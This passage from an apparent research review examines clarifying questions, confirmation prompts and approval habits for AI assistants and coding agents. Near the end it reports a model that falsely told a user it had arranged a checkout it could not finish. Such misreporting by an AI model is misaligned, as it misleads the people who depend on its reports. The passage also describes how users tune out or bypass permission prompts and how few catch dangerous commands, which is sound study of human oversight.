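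These percentages make the recovery look larger than it was. Suppose a model fixes 50 issues with full information, 30 from summaries and 40 when it asks questions. Asking questions brings it to 80% of its full-information score but closes only half of the 20-issue gap.

The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a real user might not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 60% of issues when it got a file location and 38% when it didn't. A file location makes the repair easier, but it doesn't clarify what the user wants.

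Vijayvargiya and colleagues also estimated how much information each model got from its questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku got almost the same amount, yet Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. The researchers conclude that using the information matters as much as getting it. But Haiku may just be weaker at programming, since both models reached about the same share of the score they got when given the full issue.

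### Long tasks with a detail deleted

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, extended this approach to other kinds of work. They started with tasks that agents could do, at least in part, with complete instructions, and then made them incomplete:

1. A language model finds the separate details in the instructions. It rates how much damage a wrong guess about each one would do and how easily an agent could guess it correctly.
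2. The model deletes one or two details, favouring those that are important and hard to guess.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. A detail counts as critical if they always fail without it.
4. Another model looks for instructions that now describe a different but complete task, such as "Find all users" instead of "Find all users aged 18 to 34", and the researchers drop these.

One original task is to give a spreadsheet sky-blue header cells and centred text. The shortened version is only to change the colour of the headers and make sure that "all cell values are in their cells". An agent can't work out the colour from that, so it has to ask or guess.

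This produced 285 incomplete tasks from three existing tests. Two of the tests, MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, also supplied tasks for the study of late answers described earlier. The third, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work in a software firm. Agents could ask questions of a simulated user, who answered only those about the deleted details and otherwise told the agents to use their judgment.

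The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged over five models (four on SWE-Bench Pro). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Tasks | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs) | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |
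| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |

Clarification helped on average in all three settings, but it recovered more than half of the loss in only one. The office figures are the least reliable because all 85 incomplete tasks came from 13 original tasks.

Some of the remaining gap comes from agents that didn't ask. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never used the question tool and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 11% of attempts, and neither improved. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 88% it reached with complete instructions.

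GPT-5.2's improvement is probably exaggerated. Without asking questions, it failed all 31 code tasks labelled critical and solved all the others, which suggests that the researchers used its own attempts to assign the labels. Some of those failures may have been bad luck, in which case new attempts would have gone better even without questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same critical tasks without asking any questions.

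The evidence from MCP-Atlas is cleaner, because all five models nearly always failed the 50 critical tasks there without clarifying questions. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of those tasks without questions, 70% with questions, and 100% with complete instructions.

Agents that asked questions didn't always ask about the right thing. According to a language model's review of the questions, agents failed to ask about something important in 26% of the attempts where they used the tool. Among attempts that failed, the figure was 48%. Even an agent that gets the missing detail may use it less well than if it had been in the original request, given how much worse models perform when instructions arrive over several turns.

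When agents couldn't ask questions, deleting two details from the instructions did more harm than deleting one. On MCP-Atlas, average success was 51% with one detail missing and 39% with two. When agents could ask, the averages were 71% and 73%. Missing details may be easier to notice when there are more of them. Pu and colleagues similarly suggest that agents may recognise when a detail is missing altogether, but that a vague phrase such as "the file" can lead them to make a confident wrong assumption.

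Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also tested with different descriptions of the user. When its instructions described someone sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and its progress rose by 16.7 points. It got about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions, so it seems to have dropped mainly the less useful ones.

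Missing rules may be harder to recover than these averages suggest. *AM-Bench* reports that agents rarely asked for clarification when a constraint was unclear, and it estimates only a limited improvement in how well they respected the user's constraints. It advises users to state before work starts which data an agent may open, what it may change and what needs approval.

### Search agents that keep searching

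A search agent can run into several ambiguities in one task, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench to test this. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent can answer only by finding a series of facts on the web. The researchers made one to three steps in each question ambiguous, 463 in all. They used four kinds of problem:

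- a description that fits several people or things;
- a missing date or version;
- a missing standard, such as what "best" means;
- a factual error in the question.

If the agent asks about the problem, a simulated user gives it a clue prepared to single out the right answer. The prompt doesn't mention ambiguity in one condition, but in the other it includes a warning that the question may be ambiguous and an instruction to ask when necessary.

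The warning raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Agents could also ask questions without the warning, so this difference shows the benefit of encouraging them to, not the full benefit of clarification.

Tao and colleagues also measured five models' accuracy on questions without the ambiguity, so we can calculate how much of the gap the warning closed.

| Model | No warning | Warning | No ambiguity | Share of the gap closed |
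|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% | 31% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% | 25% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1% | 24.2% | 45.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 42.9% | None |

Most of the gap remained in every case, partly because the models still asked too few questions. The average task had 2.2 ambiguous steps, but no model asked more than 1.4 questions per task, even with the warning.

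The questions were usually good. Without the warning, Qwen3.6-Max asked only about one question every 14 tasks, but 95% of its questions were about the right problem and 89% got it to the next step. Although it was one of the best models at obtaining a missing fact once it asked, it had the lowest accuracy, at 12.3%.

Agents that searched and then asked for clarification got past an ambiguous step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed without much searching and 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed. The last group's repeated searches had probably turned up several candidates, and more searching couldn't show which was right.

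These figures don't establish that asking would have helped the guessers as much, because the agents chose when to ask and may have done so when the problem was easier to recognise and describe. The 93.4% is also higher than it would be with a real user, because the clue was prepared in advance and a real user might not remember the one fact that resolves the problem.

### Deep research reports

Deep research agents write long reports, which are harder to grade than a code repair or a single fact. The October 2026 study by Wen and colleagues measured how much users lose when such agents work from an incomplete request. The agents tended to fill gaps in the request with what they had learned in training. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the study didn't measure how much clarification helps.

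The researchers removed three kinds of detail from 886 questions in three existing tests: technical terms, preferences, and limits such as a time or place. A language model scored the agents' reports by how well they met the needs in the original question. When all three kinds of detail were missing, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. Removing a limit or a technical term generally lowered scores more than removing a preference.

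One question was about how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap prey. When the question included only "a fungus" instead of the species name, the agent wrote about other species and even mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Some omissions did no harm. An agent that wasn't told a question was about moderate-to-severe eczema covered severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score.

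The agents rarely asked for the missing details. When all three kinds of detail were removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of cases, and the other two agents asked in at most 2%. An agent that asked didn't write a report, so some of GPT-5.4's loss may come from unanswered questions.

Stating an assumption didn't keep scores from falling either. In three of the four conditions, scores fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of noticing the gap. This doesn't mean that stating the assumption made the report worse, because agents may notice mainly the more serious gaps, as Wen and colleagues point out. There was also no user to correct the assumptions.

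*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the better source on the benefit of getting answers. The researchers took 100 detailed research requests, each with a matching report, and had a language model shorten the requests by 10% to 90%. Seven models then wrote reports with and without the chance to ask questions. When allowed to ask, each model could do so once while planning, three times during the research and once before writing, with one or two questions each time. GPT-5.1 played the user and based its answers on the matching report.

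Feng and colleagues scored each new report by how closely it resembled the matching one in meaning and coverage. Asking questions raised the average score by 6.4 points out of 100. The weakest model, Llama-4-Maverick, gained the most, rising from 54.8 to 65.8, while GPT-5.1 rose from 75.6 to 79.0. In 19.9% of cases, though, the report written after questions was worse than the one written without them.

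The score favours clarification in one respect, because the simulated user saw the same report the researchers used for marking. The main comparison also has no reports written from the full requests, so it doesn't show how much of the loss the questions recovered. Extra work doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost per report more than doubled when it could ask questions, but Qwen3-235B gained 5.7 points at a slightly lower cost.

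### People who feel understood

Real users, unlike simulated ones, can report whether they felt understood. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google with 163 people, who each brought their own health question. The researchers used the first three, which were interview studies with 10 to 12 people each, to develop an assistant called the Wayfinding AI.

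In the first study, ten people tried two assistants. One answered straight away and then asked questions, and the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. All ten answered the second assistant's questions, and eight preferred to wait for the answer. One participant said the second assistant was more like talking to a doctor.

In the second study, only one of ten people directly answered the assistant's questions. This version of the assistant gave long answers, with questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Some people didn't notice the questions, and others thought they were optional. One participant called them "rhetorical questions to consider". People still valued the long answers, so the researchers looked for a way to keep both the long answers and the questions.

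Their solution was a two-column layout, with the conversation and questions on the left and the best answer so far on the right. In the third study, six people preferred this layout, four preferred a single column and one had no preference.

The fourth study compared the finished assistant, the Wayfinding AI, with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was built from. Each of the 130 participants spent at least three minutes with both, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary model.

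People rated each assistant after using it and compared the two at the end. The results differ in an important way:

| | Rated separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Relevance of its questions | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Tailoring to the person | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Understanding of the person's goal | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
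| Efficiency | Wayfinding AI higher | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future question | Not asked | No clear preference |

People felt better understood, but this didn't clearly make them want to use the assistant again. One possible reason is that clarifying questions suit some needs better than others. When people wanted to know what was causing a symptom, they had longer conversations with the Wayfinding AI, averaging 5.0 turns against 3.3. For other health questions, conversation lengths didn't differ significantly.

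The questions alone may not explain these results, because only the Wayfinding AI had the two-column layout, and further training had also changed its behaviour. A fairer test would give both assistants the same layout. The study also didn't assess whether the answers were medically correct, so it is evidence of how people felt, not of whether they learned the right thing.

### People who stop checking

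If clarifying questions make people feel understood, they may check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people. Half used an assistant that asked two clarifying questions before answering, and half used one that answered immediately.

Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or choosing a flat. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. In one scenario, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to fit it themselves or have someone else do it. The requirement and the preference belonged to the same part of the decision, but the assistant asked only about the preference.

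The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance. Each person saw one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. For instance, the assistant might recommend a lock that people could fit themselves, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive. People could find every error by comparing the answer with a list of requirements that stayed on the screen. They then either accepted the answer or chose the parts they wanted changed.

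Overall, people who had answered clarifying questions accepted 60% of the assistant's answers unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. They also felt that the assistant understood their needs better, were more satisfied with it and reported less need to double-check. The table gives the main results.

| | Without questions | With questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
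| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty paragraphs accepted | 57% | 66% | No |
| Errors named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Errors people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either. All the non-significant differences in the table are in the direction of less checking. The study may have been too small to confirm them, or they could be due to chance.

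The result for the faulty paragraph matters most for interpreting the experiment. People could reject a faulty answer because they had spotted the error or because they disliked something else in it. When the assistant asked no questions, it chose the open preferences at random, so people had more to dislike. They requested a change based on personal taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% when the assistant asked first. Some of the extra acceptance of faulty answers after questions therefore came from reasonable satisfaction with the parts that were right.

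The questions also don't seem to have made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so the gap stayed about the same.

The clearest sign of a blind spot appeared within the group that answered questions. They accepted 60% of the answers unchanged when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had touched on, compared with 43% when it was in the part that no question had touched on. They also named the error less often when a question had touched on that part, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. Both differences were significant, but the difference in how many errors people later said they had noticed was not.

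Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, much as a reply in conversation signals that two people can move on. Or people may look less closely at a paragraph that matches the preference they just stated. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it received.

The main experiment also tested only one kind of error. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error that contradicted a source. The researchers therefore left factual errors out of the main experiment, so it doesn't show whether questions make those even harder to catch. The decisions had no real consequences for the participants, who might have checked more carefully if they were buying a lock with their own money.

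### When fewer errors outweigh less checking

In tests with simulated users, clarification reduces the number of wrong results. But in the experiment on everyday decisions, which kept the number of errors fixed, people accepted more of the wrong results after answering questions. Whether users end up with fewer errors depends on which effect is larger.

If people accept 52% of faulty answers after clarifying questions and 39% without them, then by a rough calculation (39 / 52 = 0.75), clarification has to reduce the share of faulty answers by more than a quarter to leave users better off. The table applies these rates to the failures that Pu and colleagues found.

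| Tasks | Failures without questions | Failures with questions | Accepted failures without questions | Accepted failures with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 56% | 27% | 22% | 14% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27% | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| TheAgentCompany | 70% | 63% | 27% | 33% |

Clarifying questions halve failures on MCP-Atlas, which easily makes up for less careful checking. On the code repairs, the two effects cancel out, and on the office tasks, users would accept more bad work than before.

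This calculation combines studies that differ in almost every respect. A failure in the first study means that all three attempts failed, while the acceptance rates come from people reading short recommendations. Someone repairing code would also run tests, which are just as thorough whether or not the assistant asked a question. The acceptance rates probably overstate the harm too, since some people accepted a faulty answer because they preferred the rest of it. Even so, the calculation shows that a small improvement in accuracy may not make up for users checking less carefully.

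No study here follows the same people through all four outcomes. The image-matching study with 76 people gives the most direct evidence on results because it measured how much real users' answers improved a picture, but it didn't measure whether those users felt understood or whether they noticed what was still wrong. There is good evidence that answers to clarifying questions can improve results, and fairly good evidence that well-placed questions make people feel understood. The evidence that questions reduce checking comes from one careful experiment with a narrow set of errors.

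An assistant can guard against that risk without asking fewer questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it should check its work most carefully in the parts it asked about, because users are least likely to catch errors there. They didn't test this, but it would require no extra effort from the user. In the sales example, an assistant that has asked about the period would check that the summary is labeled "last quarter", that the dates match the company's financial calendar, and that every figure comes from those three months.

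## The costs of asking too often

A clarifying question can improve the result and still take more of the user's time and effort than it saves. In the sales example, each question counted as about 3 minutes, but that figure combines several demands on the user that vary separately.

Most simply, each question takes time to read and answer. In the image-matching study, each extra answer took people about 46 seconds. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If it asked them a one-minute question every 20 minutes, they would spend an hour of that time on questions.

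A question also interrupts whatever else the user is doing, and a busy user may not give it much thought. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which 74% of people ignored a security message that appeared as they were closing a web page. The figure was 79% during a video and 87% while people were transferring a confirmation code. People responded much better when the message was delayed until they were free.

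Waiting for an answer can take far longer than giving one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent needs approval for every command and file change. If the user goes into an hour-long meeting and the agent stops after two minutes to ask which currency to use, the work stops for 58 minutes over a question that takes five seconds to answer.

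The user may also give up. People in the image-matching study usually stopped well before the limit on questions. They still got an image, but an assistant that won't start until it has every answer would give nothing to anyone who stopped early.

Finally, answering a question can require the user to do part of the job they wanted the assistant to do. For example, if the assistant asks which products sold best last quarter, the user has to open the sales records.

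### What agents ask about

A needless question has these drawbacks and no benefit. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents' questions sought information the user had left out. They tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as comparing products, booking a stay or sending a job offer. Simulated users with different backgrounds rephrased each instruction, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding their own. The agents could ask up to five questions per task.

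The agents asked 609 questions, roughly one for every five attempts. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were not about any requirement.

The table shows how often each model asked at least one question when a simulated user had rephrased the request. Information tasks involve finding and reporting facts, while action tasks involve doing something on a website.

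| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Total questions | Sought an omitted requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
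| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

Asking more questions didn't necessarily uncover more omitted requirements. About 24 of GPT-6 Astra's 158 questions sought an omitted requirement, compared with about 27 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 65.

Some of the questions about stated requirements, however, were confirmation requests that the user wanted. On action tasks, agents asked questions, mostly for confirmation, in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review something first, but in only 16% of the cases where the user told them to act.

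To test whether more questions would help, Li and colleagues also required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one before acting. The model then took an average of 9.5 more steps per task. On the rephrased requests, it met 42.1% of the original requirements on average, down from 43.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, the success rate fell from 58% to 47%. Five of the 36 tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In all five new failures, the simulated user answered with a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, such as the wrong year, and the agent followed it.

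This is partly a flaw in the simulation, since 78% of the simulated users' answers in the main experiment added details that weren't in the task. But real people may also make up an answer to a question they hadn't thought about. If the sales assistant asks which colours the charts should use, the user may name some just to move on, which gives the assistant another requirement to follow.

### Why people stop reading confirmation requests

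A confirmation request protects users only if they read it, and people pay less attention to messages they see often. Psychologists call this effect habituation.

In a three-week experiment with 102 students, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*) measured how people tune out repeated warnings. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before starting.

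The students refused 87% of the risky apps at first but only 64% by the end of the three weeks, even though they had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average. Refusals fell to 55% when the warning always looked the same, but only to 76% when its appearance kept changing. People's responses partly recovered after a day or more without warnings.

People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. One group saw a security warning after the first picture. The other saw it after the fifteenth, having already clicked through 14 routine notices about their score. The second group paid less attention to the warning and was less likely to heed it, especially if it looked like the notices. The researchers also tested for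 tiredness and concluded that it didn't explain the effect.

The same could happen with an assistant. Suppose it asks "All right?" before opening each of 20 files, then asks again in the same kind of box before emailing the summary to the directors. By then the user may be clicking without reading.

### Approval rates for coding agents

Coding agents provide some evidence on whether people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. But careful reviewers might approve just as many, because most of the commands are probably safe.

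In an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes 5 seconds. A user who catches 17% of dangerous commands spends about 8 hours on prompts for each one caught. If the catch rate falls to 5%, that time rises to nearly 28 hours.

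The decline fits the experiments on habituation, but the testers may also have been tired or eager to finish. Habituation within the session can't explain why they missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on. The students in the app experiment did much better at first, probably because they had just learned exactly what to refuse. The testers had no such list and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the outcome. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

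The results on habituation probably apply well to frequent yes/no confirmation requests, since users can approve those by reflex. They apply less well to clarifying questions. A user can't answer "Last quarter or the full year?" by clicking "yes", though they might start picking the first option by habit. Clarifying questions can also reduce checking in another way. In the experiment on everyday decisions, this happened after only two questions, so it doesn't depend on long repetition.

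People also seem to examine some confirmation requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely because plans are less frequent and contain more to disagree with. The plans may also be wrong more often.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered, for example, any Python program, which is almost as broad as allowing every command. Asking too often about harmless actions can therefore lead users to turn off the prompts that would warn them about harmful ones.

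### From approving to intervening

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code in ordinary use. It found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

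The study sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table shows the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
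| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, although a choice of approaches may also depend on what the user wants. The requests for test results may have handed work back to the user, if the agent could have run the tests itself. But many of the interruptions to supply context suggest that the agent should have asked earlier.

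New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

The change may not be due to experience alone. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Even if Anthropic's interpretation is right, it may not apply to other kinds of work, because programmers can test results more easily than people who ask for legal or medical advice.

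These figures measure how often Claude Code asked, not whether it needed to. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not stop at the right moments. To find out whether the questions were needed, researchers would have to compare the results with what would have happened if the agent had continued without asking.

### Several agents and one person

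Asking causes more delay when several agents need the same person. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when necessary. If two agents have questions, one has to wait while the engineer answers the other.

The October 2026 model by Wang and colleagues covers this case. It assigns a separate penalty to each period that a task remains unfinished, each search for the missing information, each notification that interrupts the person, and each answer. The agents try to keep the total penalty low.

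Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let p be the initial probability that they do, and α the probability that one search finds an answer that is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance of success. If it fails, the probability that the records contain the answer falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and the next search has a 0.21 chance of success. After a second failure, the chance drops to 0.14.

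How long an agent should keep searching depends on the cost of interrupting the person. In one of the study's examples, the person is available half the time, and a search costs a tenth as much as an answer or a period of delay. An agent with nothing else to do should ask immediately if a notification costs up to 1.5 times as much as an answer. It should wait for one failed search if the notification costs three times as much, and for three failures if it costs eight times as much.

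An agent that can do other work while it waits may do better to ask sooner, but the person may then have more questions to answer. In the study's example, there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, one search is enough to find out, and the person is available half of the time. An agent with nothing else to do searches first, so it needs the person only 50% of the time.

An agent with one unit of other work asks straight away. If the person is available, they answer while the agent works. If not, the agent searches, and needs the person only if the search fails. The person therefore answers in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of cases. The agent that asks more makes the better choice here, so asking few questions isn't always a sign of good design.

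When several agents have questions for one person, the best order for answering them depends on all the tasks. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If there is a third task whose answer can come only from the person, they should answer B's question first, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third task.

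Wang and colleagues turned this into a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its costs averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. On average, it reduced costs by 18% compared with always asking in order of urgency, 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order.

Most of this saving comes from choosing well between searching and asking, not from coordinating the agents. A version that ignored how the tasks delayed each other did only about 1% worse on average. Coordination saved more in larger simulations, about 12% with 48 tasks. A person with three or four agents may therefore gain little from coordinating them, unless that person is rarely available and searches are costly.

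The model also leaves out the important option of acting on a guess. An assistant that can write a draft and state its assumption has less reason to interrupt anyone.

### How to ask less

An assistant can interrupt the user less often by putting several questions in one message, as in the sales example. It can also hold minor questions until the user next checks in, but it shouldn't hold a question about the goal for long, because a late answer may be much less useful. Grouping approvals is riskier than grouping questions because the user could approve every action on the list with one careless "yes".

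An assistant could avoid many needless questions by remembering what the user has said. Over half of the questions in PersonaCUABench were about something already stated. The assistant also has to remember what each answer applied to, because a user who chose last quarter for one board meeting may want a different period for another. Broad rules in Claude Code can cause problems by extending permission for one command to many others.

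General information about the user doesn't replace details about the task. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a profile of each simulated user, it adjusted the length of its answers but met slightly fewer requirements on information tasks, with no clear change on action tasks. Older users got shorter answers that left out more of what they needed.

An agent can also keep looking after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In the example with a 50% chance of finding the answer, this option lowers the total cost only from 3.60 to 3.55 periods of delay. It saves time but makes the agent ask sooner, so the person answers more questions. If a question sent a notification, withdrawing it also doesn't undo the interruption. The assistant could avoid interrupting the user by adding less urgent questions to a list to check when convenient.

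The most promising way to reduce confirmation requests is to ask only before actions that are hard or impossible to undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asks before every action could drop more than 99% of its requests and still ask before every action that appears irreversible. With fewer requests to read, users may pay more attention to each one.

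But the agent has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a reversible mistake can still waste hours of work, so this rule can't replace questions before a long task.

The remaining requests should look different from routine ones. A 2025 follow-up, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, found in three experiments that changing a warning's appearance, or how people respond to it, reduced the carry-over from routine notices. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested designs that draw attention to the most important information, including some that briefly block the risky option. Before sending the sales summary, for example, the assistant could show the recipients and have the user click "Send to 8 directors" instead of "OK".

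### The case for asking more

Many models still ask too little. In PersonaCUABench, users most often left out requirements on information tasks, but only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of those cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never asked one. Models also answered too early in ClarifyMT-Bench. A rule that simply discourages questions could make such models' results worse.

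Better questions would fix only some of the failures, though. Li and colleagues looked at the cases where a model did worse with a rephrased request than with the original. In 17% of them, the model lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60%, it tried and failed to meet a requirement the user had stated.

A model can fail by not asking a question, or by asking one before checking which options are available. In one case, the user didn't give the year of a trip. Gemini 3.8 Flash assumed 2025, couldn't complete the passenger form, and still told the user that it had arranged the checkout. In another case, the agent asked for the year, and the simulated users said 2025 or 2026. Every attempt failed because the website had data only for 2024. An agent that looked at the website first could have asked the user to choose from the available dates.
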